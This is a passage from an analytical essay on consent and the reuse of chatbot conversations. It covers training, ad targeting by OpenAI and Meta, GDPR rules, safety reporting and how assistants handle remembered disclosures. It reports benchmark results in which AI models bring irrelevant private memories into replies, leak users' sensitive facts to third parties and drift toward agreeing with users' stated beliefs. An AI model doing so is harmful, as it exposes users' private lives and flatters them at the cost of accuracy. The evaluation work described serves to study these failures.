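A company might argue that it only inferred what a user's own disclosures implied. That excuses the inference but not the company's later uses of it. People constantly draw such inferences about one another. A friend who sees a woman refuse wine all evening may guess that she is pregnant, and he does nothing wrong by guessing. But he would wrong her if he passed the guess on to a shop that sells prams.

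People can also let others find out things about them that they don't know themselves. A patient who agrees to a blood test doesn't know what it will show, but she can consent because she knows that someone is looking, roughly what they are looking for, and why. In the same way, the woman could permit a company to draw conclusions about her health for a stated purpose without knowing what it would conclude. She would have to know that it was doing so, though. She doesn't learn that by typing the message or allowing training, so neither counts as consent to profiling.

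Inferences can also be wrong. Nearly a quarter of the model's first guesses were, and users have no reason to check for mistakes about things they never said. Wang and colleagues suggest ending a conversation with a summary of what it may reveal, separating what the user said from what a system could infer. This would make inferences easier to correct, but the company would have to draw conclusions it might otherwise never have drawn, and few people would want to see "possible depression" at the end of a chat about a miscarriage.

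### How ChatGPT and Meta use chats for advertising

When the campaign group Privacy International warned about advertising in chatbots in *From chatbots to adbots* (2024), OpenAI had said it was not currently interested in putting advertisements into ChatGPT. It changed its mind in January 2026. OpenAI's stated reason, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), was that advertising would let more people use its tools with fewer limits or without paying. The company was also short of money, and *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites a report that internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of the year.

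OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February. It shows them to adults on the Free plan and Go, a cheaper paid plan, but not to subscribers on more expensive plans. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. By 21 October, the company was selling advertisements in 89 countries, according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

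At launch, OpenAI matched ads to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and interactions with ads (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). Someone who asks about recipes might see an ad for meal kits. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that interprets what a user wants over several turns of a conversation, so the matching need not depend on single words.

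Christakis found that personalisation was on by default in the United States, and that it drew on past chats and stored memories if memory was also on. Users can switch personalisation off but still see advertisements based on the current chat. To avoid advertisements, they must pay for a more expensive plan or accept a free version with fewer messages and features.

OpenAI does not show conversations to advertisers, who receive totals such as views and clicks. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026) reports that OpenAI's US policy dated 30 April was the first to state explicitly that the company receives purchase data from advertisers. By August, OpenAI was also offering them a tracking pixel and custom audiences, according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). An advertiser whose campaign targets a narrow subject could guess from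 a person's click what she had been discussing. OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms* forbid advertisers from using its audience tools to identify users or infer sensitive information about them, but OpenAI can't easily see what an advertiser concludes privately.

The woman would probably see no advertisement beside her email. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, exclude advertisements from conversations about a user's sensitive health condition or about grief, but add that "a passing reference alone does not necessarily make a conversation ineligible". If she later asks for a quiet hotel and mentions the miscarriage in passing, she may see an advertisement.

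Rules about where advertisements appear also don't determine what information OpenAI uses to choose them. The system could keep advertisements out of her conversation about the miscarriage and still use a memory of it to choose them when she plans a holiday. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Markey (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat, argued that the company must not reuse intimate conversations for advertising and asked whether it would process information from sensitive ones for that purpose. OpenAI's help page says that advertisers never receive sensitive information, but this doesn't settle whether its own system may use it. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a more useful statement from OpenAI's privacy policy, which says that the company does not process sensitive data "for the purposes of inferring characteristics about a consumer". If OpenAI applies this to memories,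 it would prevent much of this use, but the company would still have to decide whether a memory such as "took two weeks off in March" is sensitive.

On 16 December 2025, Meta began using conversations with its assistant to select advertisements and other content. Meta (2025) says it does this to make them more relevant. If someone chats about hiking, Facebook may show them hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and advertisements for boots, "just as we would if you posted a reel about hiking". Meta also says that many people expect their activity to shape what they see.

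The comparison with a reel is poor because someone who posts a video about hiking wants other people to know that she hikes, whereas someone who asks an assistant a question has told only the assistant. Under contextual integrity, the change of recipient could be enough to make the same use inappropriate. Meta's point about expectations is stronger for hiking than for more personal subjects. Meta partly accepts this, saying that it does not use conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and several other subjects to show people advertisements. However, Meta does not mention posts and videos in that promise, so the woman might still see many videos about miscarriage in her feed, even if she sees no advertisements about it.

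Meta started notifying people on 7 October, ten weeks before the change, which gave them a clear deadline that most opt-out defaults lack. But its announcement describes only a partial way to stop it using conversations with its assistant. Meta will not use what someone tells the assistant on WhatsApp to personalise her other accounts unless she has added her WhatsApp account to the Accounts Center, where people link their Meta accounts. The other tools it describes only adjust which advertisements and posts people see, so the surest way to object was to stop talking to the assistant. Even someone who never uses the assistant is not fully protected. Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* notes that Facebook also records what others tell Meta's AI about a user. If the woman told it that her partner wasn't coping, Facebook could learn this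 about him.

### What European law requires

OpenAI asks for more explicit agreement in Europe. Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT-Werbung*, reports that OpenAI's EU privacy policy bases personalised advertising on consent and generic advertising on the company's legitimate interest. Generic advertisements use the current chat, location, time of day and type of device. According to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, users will have to opt in before personalisation begins, and OpenAI is not initially offering personalised advertisements in the European Economic Area. A user in Boston would therefore have to turn personalisation off to avoid it, while a user in Dublin who typed the same message, meaning the same thing, would not.

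Meta's experience explains the caution. Digiday's *OpenAI builds offerings on consent as it expands ChatGPT ads to Europe* recounts how Meta first claimed that personalised advertising was part of its contract with users. Regulators rejected this and fined the company €390 million in January 2023. Meta then relied on legitimate interest, lost that argument too, and eventually asked for consent.

Under the GDPR, a company may collect personal data only for specified purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. Article 6(4) lists what the company must consider before using data for a new purpose without consent or a specific law that allows it. The table applies the list to the woman's message, taking help with her email as the original purpose.

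| Factor | Training a general model | Profiling her for advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Link with the original purpose | Moderate, since it may improve the same kind of help | Weak, since advertisements pay for the help but aren't part of it |
| Context, including her relationship with the company | She came for private help and may not expect training | She came for private help and was not shopping |
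| Nature of the data | Health | Health, recorded as a fact about her |
| Possible consequences | Usually none for her, with a small risk of memorisation | Painful reminders, or exposure to anyone who sees her screen |
| Safeguards | The company can remove identifying details | The company has to keep the link to her account |

Training does better than advertising on most of these factors, though the sensitivity of the data counts heavily against both uses. A company can avoid the test by naming training and advertising as purposes when it first collects the data, but it then needs a legal ground for each. The test matters most when a company adds a purpose later, as OpenAI did with advertising. Under the GDPR, anyone can stop a company from profiling them for direct marketing simply by objecting, but a company that trains on the basis of legitimate interest can continue despite an objection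 if it shows compelling grounds.

Compatibility is not enough for health data. Article 9 prohibits using it, or data about matters such as religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless one of ten exceptions applies. The exceptions don't include legitimate interest or the need to perform a contract, so a company may need the woman's explicit consent even to write the email. It could easily ask for that, but her consent would cover only the email.

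The Court of Justice has applied Article 9 to inferences about people as well as to what they state. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, it held that the name of a person's partner can count as sensitive data because it may reveal the person's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Facebook, it held that Article 9's prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. An entry in the woman's profile reading "probably depressed" would therefore be health data even if she had never mentioned depression and did not have it.

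A 2024 judgment comes closest to addressing whether disclosing information counts as permission to use it. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had mentioned his homosexuality during a public panel discussion. The court held that this did not entitle Facebook to use other data about his sexual orientation to personalise advertising. If a public statement does not permit profiling on the same subject, a message to an assistant is even less likely to permit it.

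Article 9 also poses a problem for training. In the 2023 Facebook case, the court held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, the prohibition covers the whole set. On a strict reading, a company that trains on Europeans' chats must filter out the health data or find an exception, and a general training setting that is on by default is not explicit consent. Even the woman's explicit consent would not cover what she said about her partner's state of mind. Filtering out such conversations would protect them both.

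### One permission or several?

Companies have some reason to prefer a single permission to improve their services. Users already face too many questions, and people given six separate settings may read none of them. Advertising also pays for the free service users came for. The ChatGPT users surveyed by Tran and colleagues rated personalised advertising about as appropriate as training, so perhaps users care less than lawyers do about the distinction between the two.

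But similar average ratings don't show that the same people accept both uses, and someone who accepts one hasn't thereby permitted the other. "Improve" also has two meanings here. Training may make the assistant better at writing emails, while profiling for advertising makes the company better at selling access to the woman's attention. She may benefit from the profiling only because the money keeps the service cheap. Even if the same company does both, permission for training doesn't cover profiling, just as consent to surgery on an ear doesn't allow the same surgeon to operate on a foot.

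The timing of the changes also gives reason to doubt that one permission covers everything. A user who left training on in 2024, when OpenAI had said it wasn't interested in advertising in ChatGPT, cannot have meant to allow advertising. OpenAI's help page does not exclude chats written before advertising began from the "past chats" it may use for personalisation.

Requiring separate permission for each purpose becomes absurd if every engineering task counts as a purpose. Nobody needs to be asked separately about training a model to spell better and training it to be more polite. A workable rule is to ask separately about two uses when a sensible person could want only one of them because they would affect her differently. Training and profiling clearly differ in this way. So do profiling to tailor the assistant's answers and profiling to choose advertisements, even if both use the same stored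 facts. This rule would add only a few questions, and a company could ask each one when it first wanted to begin that use. OpenAI already has separate settings for training and for personalised advertising, which shows that the rule is practicable.

Different kinds of advertising need different permission. If the woman asks for help choosing a mattress and sees an advertisement for one, the company can select the advertisement from her question alone and keep no conclusion about her. This resembles an advertisement beside a magazine article on mattresses, and a clear notice may be enough. If the company shows her the mattress because it has inferred from her other chats that grief is keeping her awake, it needs her permission to draw that conclusion and to sell advertising based on it.

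## Can reuse be right without consent?

A doctor who diagnoses measles usually has to report the case to the health authorities, whether or not the patient agrees. The report can prevent an outbreak, so a patient who objected would have a weak complaint. Some defenders of reusing chats argue similarly. They say the woman who asked for help with an email after her miscarriage may have agreed only to that help, but some further uses could still be right.

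### Weighing interests

European law contains the most detailed version of this argument. Under the GDPR, a company may use personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest in doing so, and developers often rely on this ground for training. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains how regulators should apply the test to AI models. A company must pass all three steps:

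1. It must have an interest that is lawful, clearly described and real rather than speculative. Developing an assistant that helps users can qualify.
2. It must need the data. Using the data has to serve the interest, and there must be no less intrusive way to do so.
3. Its interest must not give way to the interests and rights of the people concerned. This depends on the kind of data, the context, the likely consequences and what people could reasonably expect.

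Training on the woman's message passes the first step easily. On the second, the company can argue it needs real conversations because invented ones miss how people write when upset. But it doesn't obviously need hers, since it could invite volunteers or leave out chats about health.

The third step is the hardest. According to the EDPB, people don't necessarily expect training just because a privacy policy mentions it. It says regulators should also consider whether people had made the data public, and whether the company would use it to tailor one person's service or to change everyone's. The woman's message was private, and training would change the service for everyone. In its 2023 Facebook case, the Court of Justice doubted that "product improvement" could outweigh the interests of users who could not reasonably expect such extensive use of their data. Because the woman's message concerns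 her health, the company would also need an Article 9 exception.

Safeguards can tip the balance toward allowing reuse if they go beyond what the law already requires. The opinion's examples include replacing names with fake ones, leaving time between collecting data and training on it, and offering an unconditional opt-out from the start. The woman's ability to turn the switch off therefore makes training easier to justify, even though leaving it on is poor evidence that she agreed.

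Weighing interests is attractive because it counts benefits to other people. If every use needs consent, a refusal is final, however slight the reason. Suppose training on such chats taught the assistant to recognise signs of a dangerous infection after a miscarriage. It might then be reasonable to use the chats of someone who would merely prefer to be left out.

The company that weighs whether reuse is justified also profits from deciding that it is. A regulator may later disagree, but by then the company may have trained the model. Users can object only if they know how, and most of those Malki and colleagues surveyed did not know they could opt out.

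### Public posts and private chats

The Higher Regional Court of Cologne applied the test to Meta on 23 May 2025, when it refused a request from a consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia for an urgent order to stop the company training AI on public posts. Meta relied on its economic interest in developing and marketing a new AI product (Taylor Wessing, 2025). According to heise online's *Urgent decision*, the court held that Meta did not need separate consent and had no equally effective, less intrusive method, because training required large amounts of data that nobody could reliably anonymise in full.

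The court relied heavily on the posts being public. BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR* reports that the court saw no additional risk of disclosure from training, since anyone could already see the posts. Meta also removed identifying details and let users exclude their posts, either by objecting or by making them private. The court thought that users could expect AI training on anything they posted from 10 June 2024, when Meta announced it, but could not establish that they could have expected it for earlier posts. On sensitive information, heise online's *Cologne ruling* quotes the court as saying that people who post about themselves publicly must know "that this data can be viewed by anyone".

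Most of this reasoning does not help a company that wants to train on private chats. The woman told nobody at work about her miscarriage, so a model that reproduced her words could disclose something new. The need for large amounts of data and the value of an opt-out do carry over. The ruling is final only for the urgent procedure, and the parties can still bring full proceedings. Christakis notes that lawyers and regulators have concentrated on data collected from the web and largely neglected conversations with chatbots.

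In November 2025, the European Commission proposed stating in the GDPR that AI development can rest on legitimate interest. The clause is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The Commission's version included an unconditional right to object, according to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*. The Council, which represents the member states, rejected the clause in a draft of 15 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Similar language was back five weeks later, according to Tar and Newman's *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says* (2026). On 21 October, the Council agreed a negotiating position that includes it.

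Under the Council's text, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Daten-Omnibus*, companies would still have to weigh people's interests, and people could still object under the existing rules. A training set could contain health data only incidentally. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if deletion was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. It is unclear what "incidentally" would mean for a chatbot provider that knows many of its users write about their health.

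noyb, Max Schrems's campaign group, reads the text as far more permissive. Its *AI* (2026) argues that the text would automatically treat companies' interests as overriding, even for things people typed into chats decades ago. Cornelißen's reading fits better with the legal ground named in the text, which includes weighing interests. But noyb is right that the main safeguards repeat duties companies already have, and the EDPB does not count such duties as extra protection.

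The clause was not law in December 2026. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*), and it can negotiate with the Council only after that. In October, Parliament's political camps were still far apart (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*).

### Research that nobody agreed to

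Medical researchers often study old patient records without asking the patients. Under the US Common Rule, an institutional review board can waive consent if the study meets certain conditions. AI developers also study their users' conversations, and the same conditions can be used to assess that research.

Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) began with about 4.5 million conversations from free and paid consumer accounts. It found that 2.9 per cent were emotional or personal, such as requests for relationship advice or comfort. The company used Clio, a tool in which models summarise conversations, leave out identifying details and group the summaries by subject. Researchers then study the groups instead of reading individual chats. Such a study could include a conversation like the woman's.

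| Condition for a waiver | Anthropic's study |
|---|---|
| The study poses no more than minimal risk | Probably met, since researchers saw patterns rather than people |
| Researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver | Doubtful, since the company can put a question to users when they log in |
| They could not practicably do it without identifiable information, if they use any | Partly met, since Clio has to start from the original text but drops identifying details |
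| The waiver does not harm people's rights or welfare | Depends on whether users had reason to expect such research |
| People receive relevant information afterwards, where appropriate | Partly met, since Anthropic published the results, but a user cannot tell whether her chats were included |

The Common Rule did not bind Anthropic here, but its conditions are still a useful test of whether the research was right.

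The condition on practicability is the most contentious. Academic researchers have shown that asking for consent is possible. For the WildChat dataset, released in 2024, Wenting Zhao and colleagues offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to let them collect their conversations, and gathered about a million. But they hosted the service on a website popular with programmers and didn't require an account, which probably attracted unusual users. A developer could fairly argue that volunteers cannot show how common emotional conversations are among ordinary users. This argument works better for measuring how people use a product than for improving it, because a skewed sample matters less for improvement.

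This kind of research can also protect users. Without it, nobody outside the companies would know much about how many people depend on chatbots for comfort, or whether they feel worse afterwards. If the woman's chat helped to answer these questions and no person read it, she would have little to complain about.

But the company chooses the questions, decides how much risk is acceptable and can leave embarrassing results unpublished. An outside ethics board would remove much of this objection.

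A waiver also covers a single study, whose purpose and risks a board can examine, but training has no such limits. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with recordings of brain activity. Hospitals and laboratories collected some of these recordings decades ago under strict rules, and developers now combine them with commercial data to train models for open-ended purposes. A board that approved an epilepsy study could not have assessed a model that may later be used in a consumer headband.

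### Telling the police or the family

The case for acting without consent is strongest when someone's life is in danger. In August 2025, OpenAI said that when its systems detect a user planning to harm other people, a small team reviews the conversation and can close the account. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company may tell the police. It said it was not reporting self-harm cases at the time, out of respect for users' privacy. The following month it introduced parental controls, under which it may alert the parents of a teenager with a linked account if reviewers see signs of acute distress.

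On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal reported that in June 2025 OpenAI had flagged the attacker's conversations about gun violence, and that employees had debated whether to alert the police. The company closed the account but did not report it, because it saw no credible and imminent plan. Later in February, it told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria for reporting accounts to the police and would have reported this one under the new criteria.

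Nobody thinks OpenAI needed the attacker's permission to call the police. A person who plans to kill someone has no right to have the plan kept secret. US law takes a similar view even of therapists, who have strong duties of confidentiality. In *Tarasoff* (1976), a student had told a psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim.

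But a company has to act before it knows the outcome, and false alarms also do harm. The New York Times reported in 2022 on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's swollen groin at a nurse's request. Google's software flagged the photographs as child abuse, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore the account.

Such errors are hard to avoid when the danger is rare. Suppose that ten users in a million are planning violence, and that a classifier detects all of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. It will flag about 1,010 people, of whom ten are dangerous. A company that sent every alert to the police would be wrong about 99 per cent of the time. This is a good reason to have a person read flagged chats before anyone calls the police, even though that reading is also an intrusion. A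 company with looser criteria will miss fewer attackers but report more people who were venting, writing fiction or asking for help with frightening thoughts.

People who expect to be reported may also stop confiding. Someone with thoughts of suicide who fears a visit from the police might tell nobody. This is a reason to offer a helpline first and to involve family or emergency services only when the danger is immediate.

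Danger can justify reusing a chat without consent, but only in ways that help prevent harm. If a classifier flags the woman's messages about her panic attacks, a trained reviewer may have good reason to check whether she is safe. That doesn't give the company the right to train its general models on the chat or to show her advertisements for therapy. Christakis recommends that companies separate safety, analytics and training in their settings, which would make it harder to pass off analytics or training as safety work.

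### The norms of the setting

Contextual integrity is a more general replacement for consent, because it treats consent as only one of several terms on which information can properly be shared. A hospital may be acting appropriately when it sends cancer diagnoses to a national registry without asking the patients, and an employer may be acting inappropriately even if it gets a worker to "agree" to hand over her medical file.

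Nissenbaum presumes that a new flow of information is wrong if it breaks the settled norms of its setting. A company can overcome this presumption by showing that the new flow serves the setting's purposes and values better than the old norms do. Checking chats for dangerous medical advice might meet this test, since people come to an assistant for reliable help, but using a conversation about grief to choose advertisements probably would not.

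Nissenbaum's theory protects people who never read a notice, but it needs existing norms to start from, and there are few for assistants. Companies can also create norms by continuing a practice long enough. If every provider trains on chats for ten years, most users will come to expect it. Nissenbaum appeals to purposes to keep a practice from becoming right merely because it is common. But the answer then depends on what an assistant is for, and a company and a grieving user may disagree about that.

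### Loyalty

The law professor Jack Balkin argues that companies that hold people's data should be treated as "information fiduciaries". A fiduciary, such as a doctor or lawyer, must act in another person's interests because that person depends on them and cannot easily check what they do. Under Balkin's proposal, online companies would owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though narrower than a doctor's. Above all, they could not win people's trust and then use their information against them.

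Chatbot providers generally have no such duty. Christakis quotes Jennifer King, who testified to the US Congress in November 2025 that general-purpose chatbots have "no fiduciary or professional responsibility" to put users' well-being above their business model.

A duty of loyalty would suit the woman's situation because it does not depend on what she read or clicked. It could protect her even from uses she had agreed to, just as a lawyer's conflict of interest is not always resolved by the client signing a form. Profiling her grief to sell her things would be hard to reconcile with this duty. Training on what she said might be permissible if the company removed identifying details and protected her from exposure.

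Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company cannot be loyal to its users when its directors owe duties to shareholders, who profit from exploiting users' data. Balkin replies that directors may pursue profit only within the law, so a legal duty to users would take priority. This answers the point about company law, but their objection is harder to answer when a company earns most of its money from advertising, because a court would have to decide how much of the business is disloyal. A vague duty might do little more than let companies promote themselves as trustworthy.

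### Deciding together

Citizens could also decide as a group. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes consent assemblies, in which randomly chosen people decide on a use of data on behalf of everyone it affects. These are modelled on citizens' assemblies, which Ireland has used for questions such as abortion. Organisers of citizens' assemblies typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people and select 30 to 200 of the volunteers, so that the panel resembles the population. For a consent assembly, they might also select members to balance attitudes to privacy.

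A data protection authority could run the process. Members would hear from and question companies, lawyers, engineers and campaigners, and deliberate in small groups. They could accept a use, accept it on conditions or reject it. They would generally consider one purpose at a time across many companies, and pass on only recommendations with at least 75 per cent support.

Kyi and colleagues imagine a start-up that wants to train a model and offers to pay several platforms for their users' images. The users had agreed to "sharing data with third parties". The assembly includes people who never used the platforms, because they may appear in other people's photographs. The assembly refuses the offer because nobody could have foreseen this use when they agreed. Kyi and colleagues wrote the outcome themselves, so the story illustrates the procedure but is not evidence of what a real assembly would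 decide.

An assembly would address two problems with individual consent. Its members would have days to understand training, while users spend a few seconds reading a notice. It could also represent people whom users talk about, such as the woman's partner, whose state of mind she described and who has no setting for opting out.

But a panel cannot waive the woman's rights for her. Kyi and colleagues accept that their proposal reduces individual autonomy, that it may take a lot of time and that companies may try to influence the members. They would let individuals opt out, which helps only people who have heard of the decision. The 75 per cent rule is also a problem, because if 60 per cent of a panel favoured a use, it would make no recommendation and the existing default would presumably continue. Kyi and colleagues also suggest that assemblies could recommend defaults for individuals to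 accept or change. This more modest role is easier to defend, because the assembly would replace the company's choice of default and users could still choose for themselves.

### Why none of this is consent

In 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week to test whether emotions spread through social networks. The study, published in 2014, stated that users had agreed to Facebook's data policy, "constituting informed consent for this research". The journal later published an expression of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out. Facebook could have argued that the experiment was justified because it was useful and its effects were tiny, and others could have questioned whether those reasons were enough, but the claim of consent made that argument seem unnecessary.

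Someone who acts rightly without consent may still owe the other person something that they wouldn't owe if that person had consented. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. The hiker does nothing wrong, but still owes the owner for the furniture. If the owner had said "burn whatever you like", the hiker would owe nothing. Similarly, a company that reads a private chat to prevent a death, and turns out to be mistaken, may have acted rightly and still owe the user an explanation and an apology.

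Each justification also gives the woman a different way to disagree:

| Justification | Who decides | What she can dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | She does | Whether she agreed, and to what |
| Legitimate interest | The company, subject to regulators and courts | Whether the company needed the data and weighed her interests fairly |
| Research waiver | An ethics board | Whether the study met the conditions |
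| Safety | The company's reviewers | Whether the danger was real and the response proportionate |
| Norms of the setting | Whoever applies the theory | Whether the use serves what people come to an assistant for |
| Duty of loyalty | A court, after a complaint | Whether the company used her trust against her |
| Consent assembly | The panel | Whether it represented people like her, and whether she can opt out |

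If a company tells a user that she consented, she can only reply that she didn't, and she may blame herself for not reading the terms. If it tells her that it trains on chats because it believes the benefits outweigh the effects on users, she can ask what the benefits are, why it needs her chats and who checked. A company that relies on legitimate interest should therefore replace "you agreed to let us train on your chats" with "we train on your chats unless you object", and give its reasons next to the opt-out switch.

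## What should the assistant itself infer about permission?

A company decides in advance whether to train on chats or use them for advertising, but the assistant can make other uses of them in its own replies. Months after the miscarriage, a model that still has access to the woman's history may mention it to her, include it in a message to someone else, or assure her that nobody will ever know.

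The assistant writes the user's email to her manager. Later she asks it for holiday ideas, then has it book a hotel as an agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks in other applications on a user's behalf. At some point she also asks, "Is this private?" In each case, the assistant could follow one of three rules: use anything it knows that helps, use a disclosure only for the purpose it served, or ask when unsure.

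| Moment | Use anything that helps | Use it only for its purpose | Ask when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday ideas | Steers her away from family resorts, but may put the miscarriage on her screen | Never mentions it, but may suggest a hotel with a baby club | The question itself brings it up |
| Email to the manager | Makes the strongest case for leave, and tells someone she had not told | Unclear, because she disclosed it for the email but not to the manager | Costs her one short question |
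| Hotel booking | May tell the hotel why she wants quiet | Tells the hotel nothing, even if the reason would help her | Holds up the booking until she answers |
| "Is this private?" | Could excuse a comforting answer that is false | Gives no guidance | Can find out whom she is worried about, but she still needs an answer |

The second rule resembles the test of what a request needs, applied to each reply separately. It is the best starting point, although all the rules fail in some of these cases.

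### An old disclosure in a new chat

An assistant's memory is usually a list of facts about the user, placed in the text that the model reads at the start of each conversation, as Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *PersistBench*. The model would therefore read a line about the miscarriage even when the woman asked about beaches, and it would have to avoid using it.

Many models are bad at this. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 of them 200 requests, each with a list of remembered facts that included some from an unrelated part of the user's life. A model failed a test if it clearly brought an irrelevant fact into at least one of three replies. The median failure rate was 53 per cent, and rates ranged from 4 per cent (GPT-5.2) to 91 per cent (a version of Qwen3).

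Users should encounter such failures much less often than that, because the researchers searched for combinations of facts and requests that made models fail. When they shuffled the memories among the requests at random, failure rates fell by a factor of two to twelve. The differences between models are more informative than the rates themselves, since all the models faced the same tests.

The study also tested instructions similar to the first two rules. One told models to personalise every response, and another told them to ignore memories unless strictly necessary. Each did well on one measure but worse on the other. A third instruction, which a program had refined using models' mistakes, told them to separate directly relevant, loosely relevant and irrelevant memories, and it balanced the two measures better.

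Following the second rule by filtering memories before the model sees them can also remove many memories the model needs. A strict filter that passed on only memories similar in meaning to the request cut intrusions from 50 per cent to zero, but failures on separate tests, where the model needed a memory to answer well, rose from 20 to 97 per cent. Better models can avoid some of this trade-off. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 18 per cent of the intrusion tests and only 2 per cent of the useful-memory tests, while GPT-4o failed 13 and 53 per cent.

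The holiday request is harder than most of these tests because the miscarriage may well be relevant. The woman might hate to spend a week among newborn babies. The assistant could suggest somewhere else without giving the reason, which would spare her a reminder and keep the subject off her screen. But she could not correct a guess she didn't know about, and she might have been hoping for a family resort where she could take her nieces.

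Asking whether to allow for the miscarriage would bring it up, which she might not want. A neutral question, such as whether there is anything she would rather avoid, reveals nothing and takes her one line to answer. The assistant could also have asked, once she had her draft, whether she wanted it to remember what she had said. That would have been a better time to ask, because she was already thinking about the miscarriage.

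Memory can also distort an answer without exposing anything. Suppose she once wrote that she must have caused the miscarriage by working too hard, and later asks what causes miscarriages. She mentioned her guilt to explain how she felt, so the assistant has no reason to treat it as medical evidence. In another 200 of Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, a remembered belief or trait could push the model towards agreeing with the user, and the median model failed nearly all of them.

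### What the manager needs to know

The assistant should write that she needs two weeks' leave for health reasons, leave out the miscarriage, her panic attacks and her partner, and offer below the draft to say more if she wishes. The purpose rule might seem to allow mentioning the miscarriage, since she described it to get the email, but nobody at work knows about it, and she asked for leave rather than help breaking the news. Leaving these details out is safer because she can add a sentence if the draft is too discreet, but she can't make her manager forget what she sent without reading carefully.

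Researchers began testing this kind of judgement in 2023 with ConfAIde, a set of tests based on contextual integrity. At the easiest level, models rated how sensitive various kinds of information were. At the hardest, they had to write up a meeting without revealing something one attendee was not supposed to know. GPT-4 revealed private information inappropriately 39 per cent of the time, according to *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025), a later test with the same first author.

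The newer test uses many facts about each person instead of a single secret. Mireshghallah and colleagues invented ten people, with an average of 147 facts each about matters such as money, health and relationships, and 49 tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. They had GPT-5 judge whether each fact was necessary or inappropriate for each task, from the viewpoints of three people with different attitudes to privacy, and scored only the facts on which all three judgments matched. Eight models wrote the messages, five times for each task.

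| Model | Inappropriate facts revealed at least once | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69% | 58% |

The first column counts a fact as revealed if it turned up in any of the five versions of any message where it did not belong, so it doesn't mean that GPT-5 leaked something in a quarter of its messages. With one version of each, GPT-5's rate was 0.1 per cent after one task and 9.6 per cent after 40. Small risks add up in this way. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly revealing a certain fact in each message, and the messages are independent, the chance that it has revealed the fact after 100 messages is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 per cent.

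The startling disclosures included a message telling a landlord that the user's nursing licence had been suspended, and another giving a human resources department the case number of a divorce. The second mistake is more typical. Human resources needed to know about the divorce to update the user's benefits, but didn't need the case number. Similarly, the woman's manager may need the dates and a general reason, and a model could make the same mistake by adding the rest.

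When told to include only the bare minimum, GPT-5 made fewer inappropriate disclosures but also left out facts the recipient needed. Having a model reason before answering worked better in the one comparison Mireshghallah and colleagues made, reducing disclosures while keeping the messages about as complete.

These results don't test the third rule, because the models were instructed to output only the finished message and so could not ask the user anything. The scoring also left out the facts on which the three viewpoints disagreed, where asking would be most useful. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025) points out that general norms miss individual preferences. One woman in this position would want her manager to know and another would be horrified, and the assistant can't infer from what people usually prefer which of them it is writing for.

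### Acting on her behalf

In a chat, the woman can catch a mistake before anyone else sees it, but an agent may send the message itself. Suppose the hotel's website has a box for special requests, and the agent writes that the guest has recently lost a pregnancy and would like to be away from families. A request for a quiet room would have been enough. An agent can usually pass on what the user needs without giving the reason, so the purpose rule is easy to follow.

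Sometimes giving the reason for a request gets it granted. If she has to cancel a flight and the airline gives refunds for medical emergencies, telling it about the miscarriage could save her several hundred dollars. The agent should ask her first, because she might prefer to lose the money. Interrupting her is easy to justify because the airline would be a new recipient and she could not take the information back. She could avoid repeated questions by giving a standing instruction, such as never to mention her health to a company without checking.

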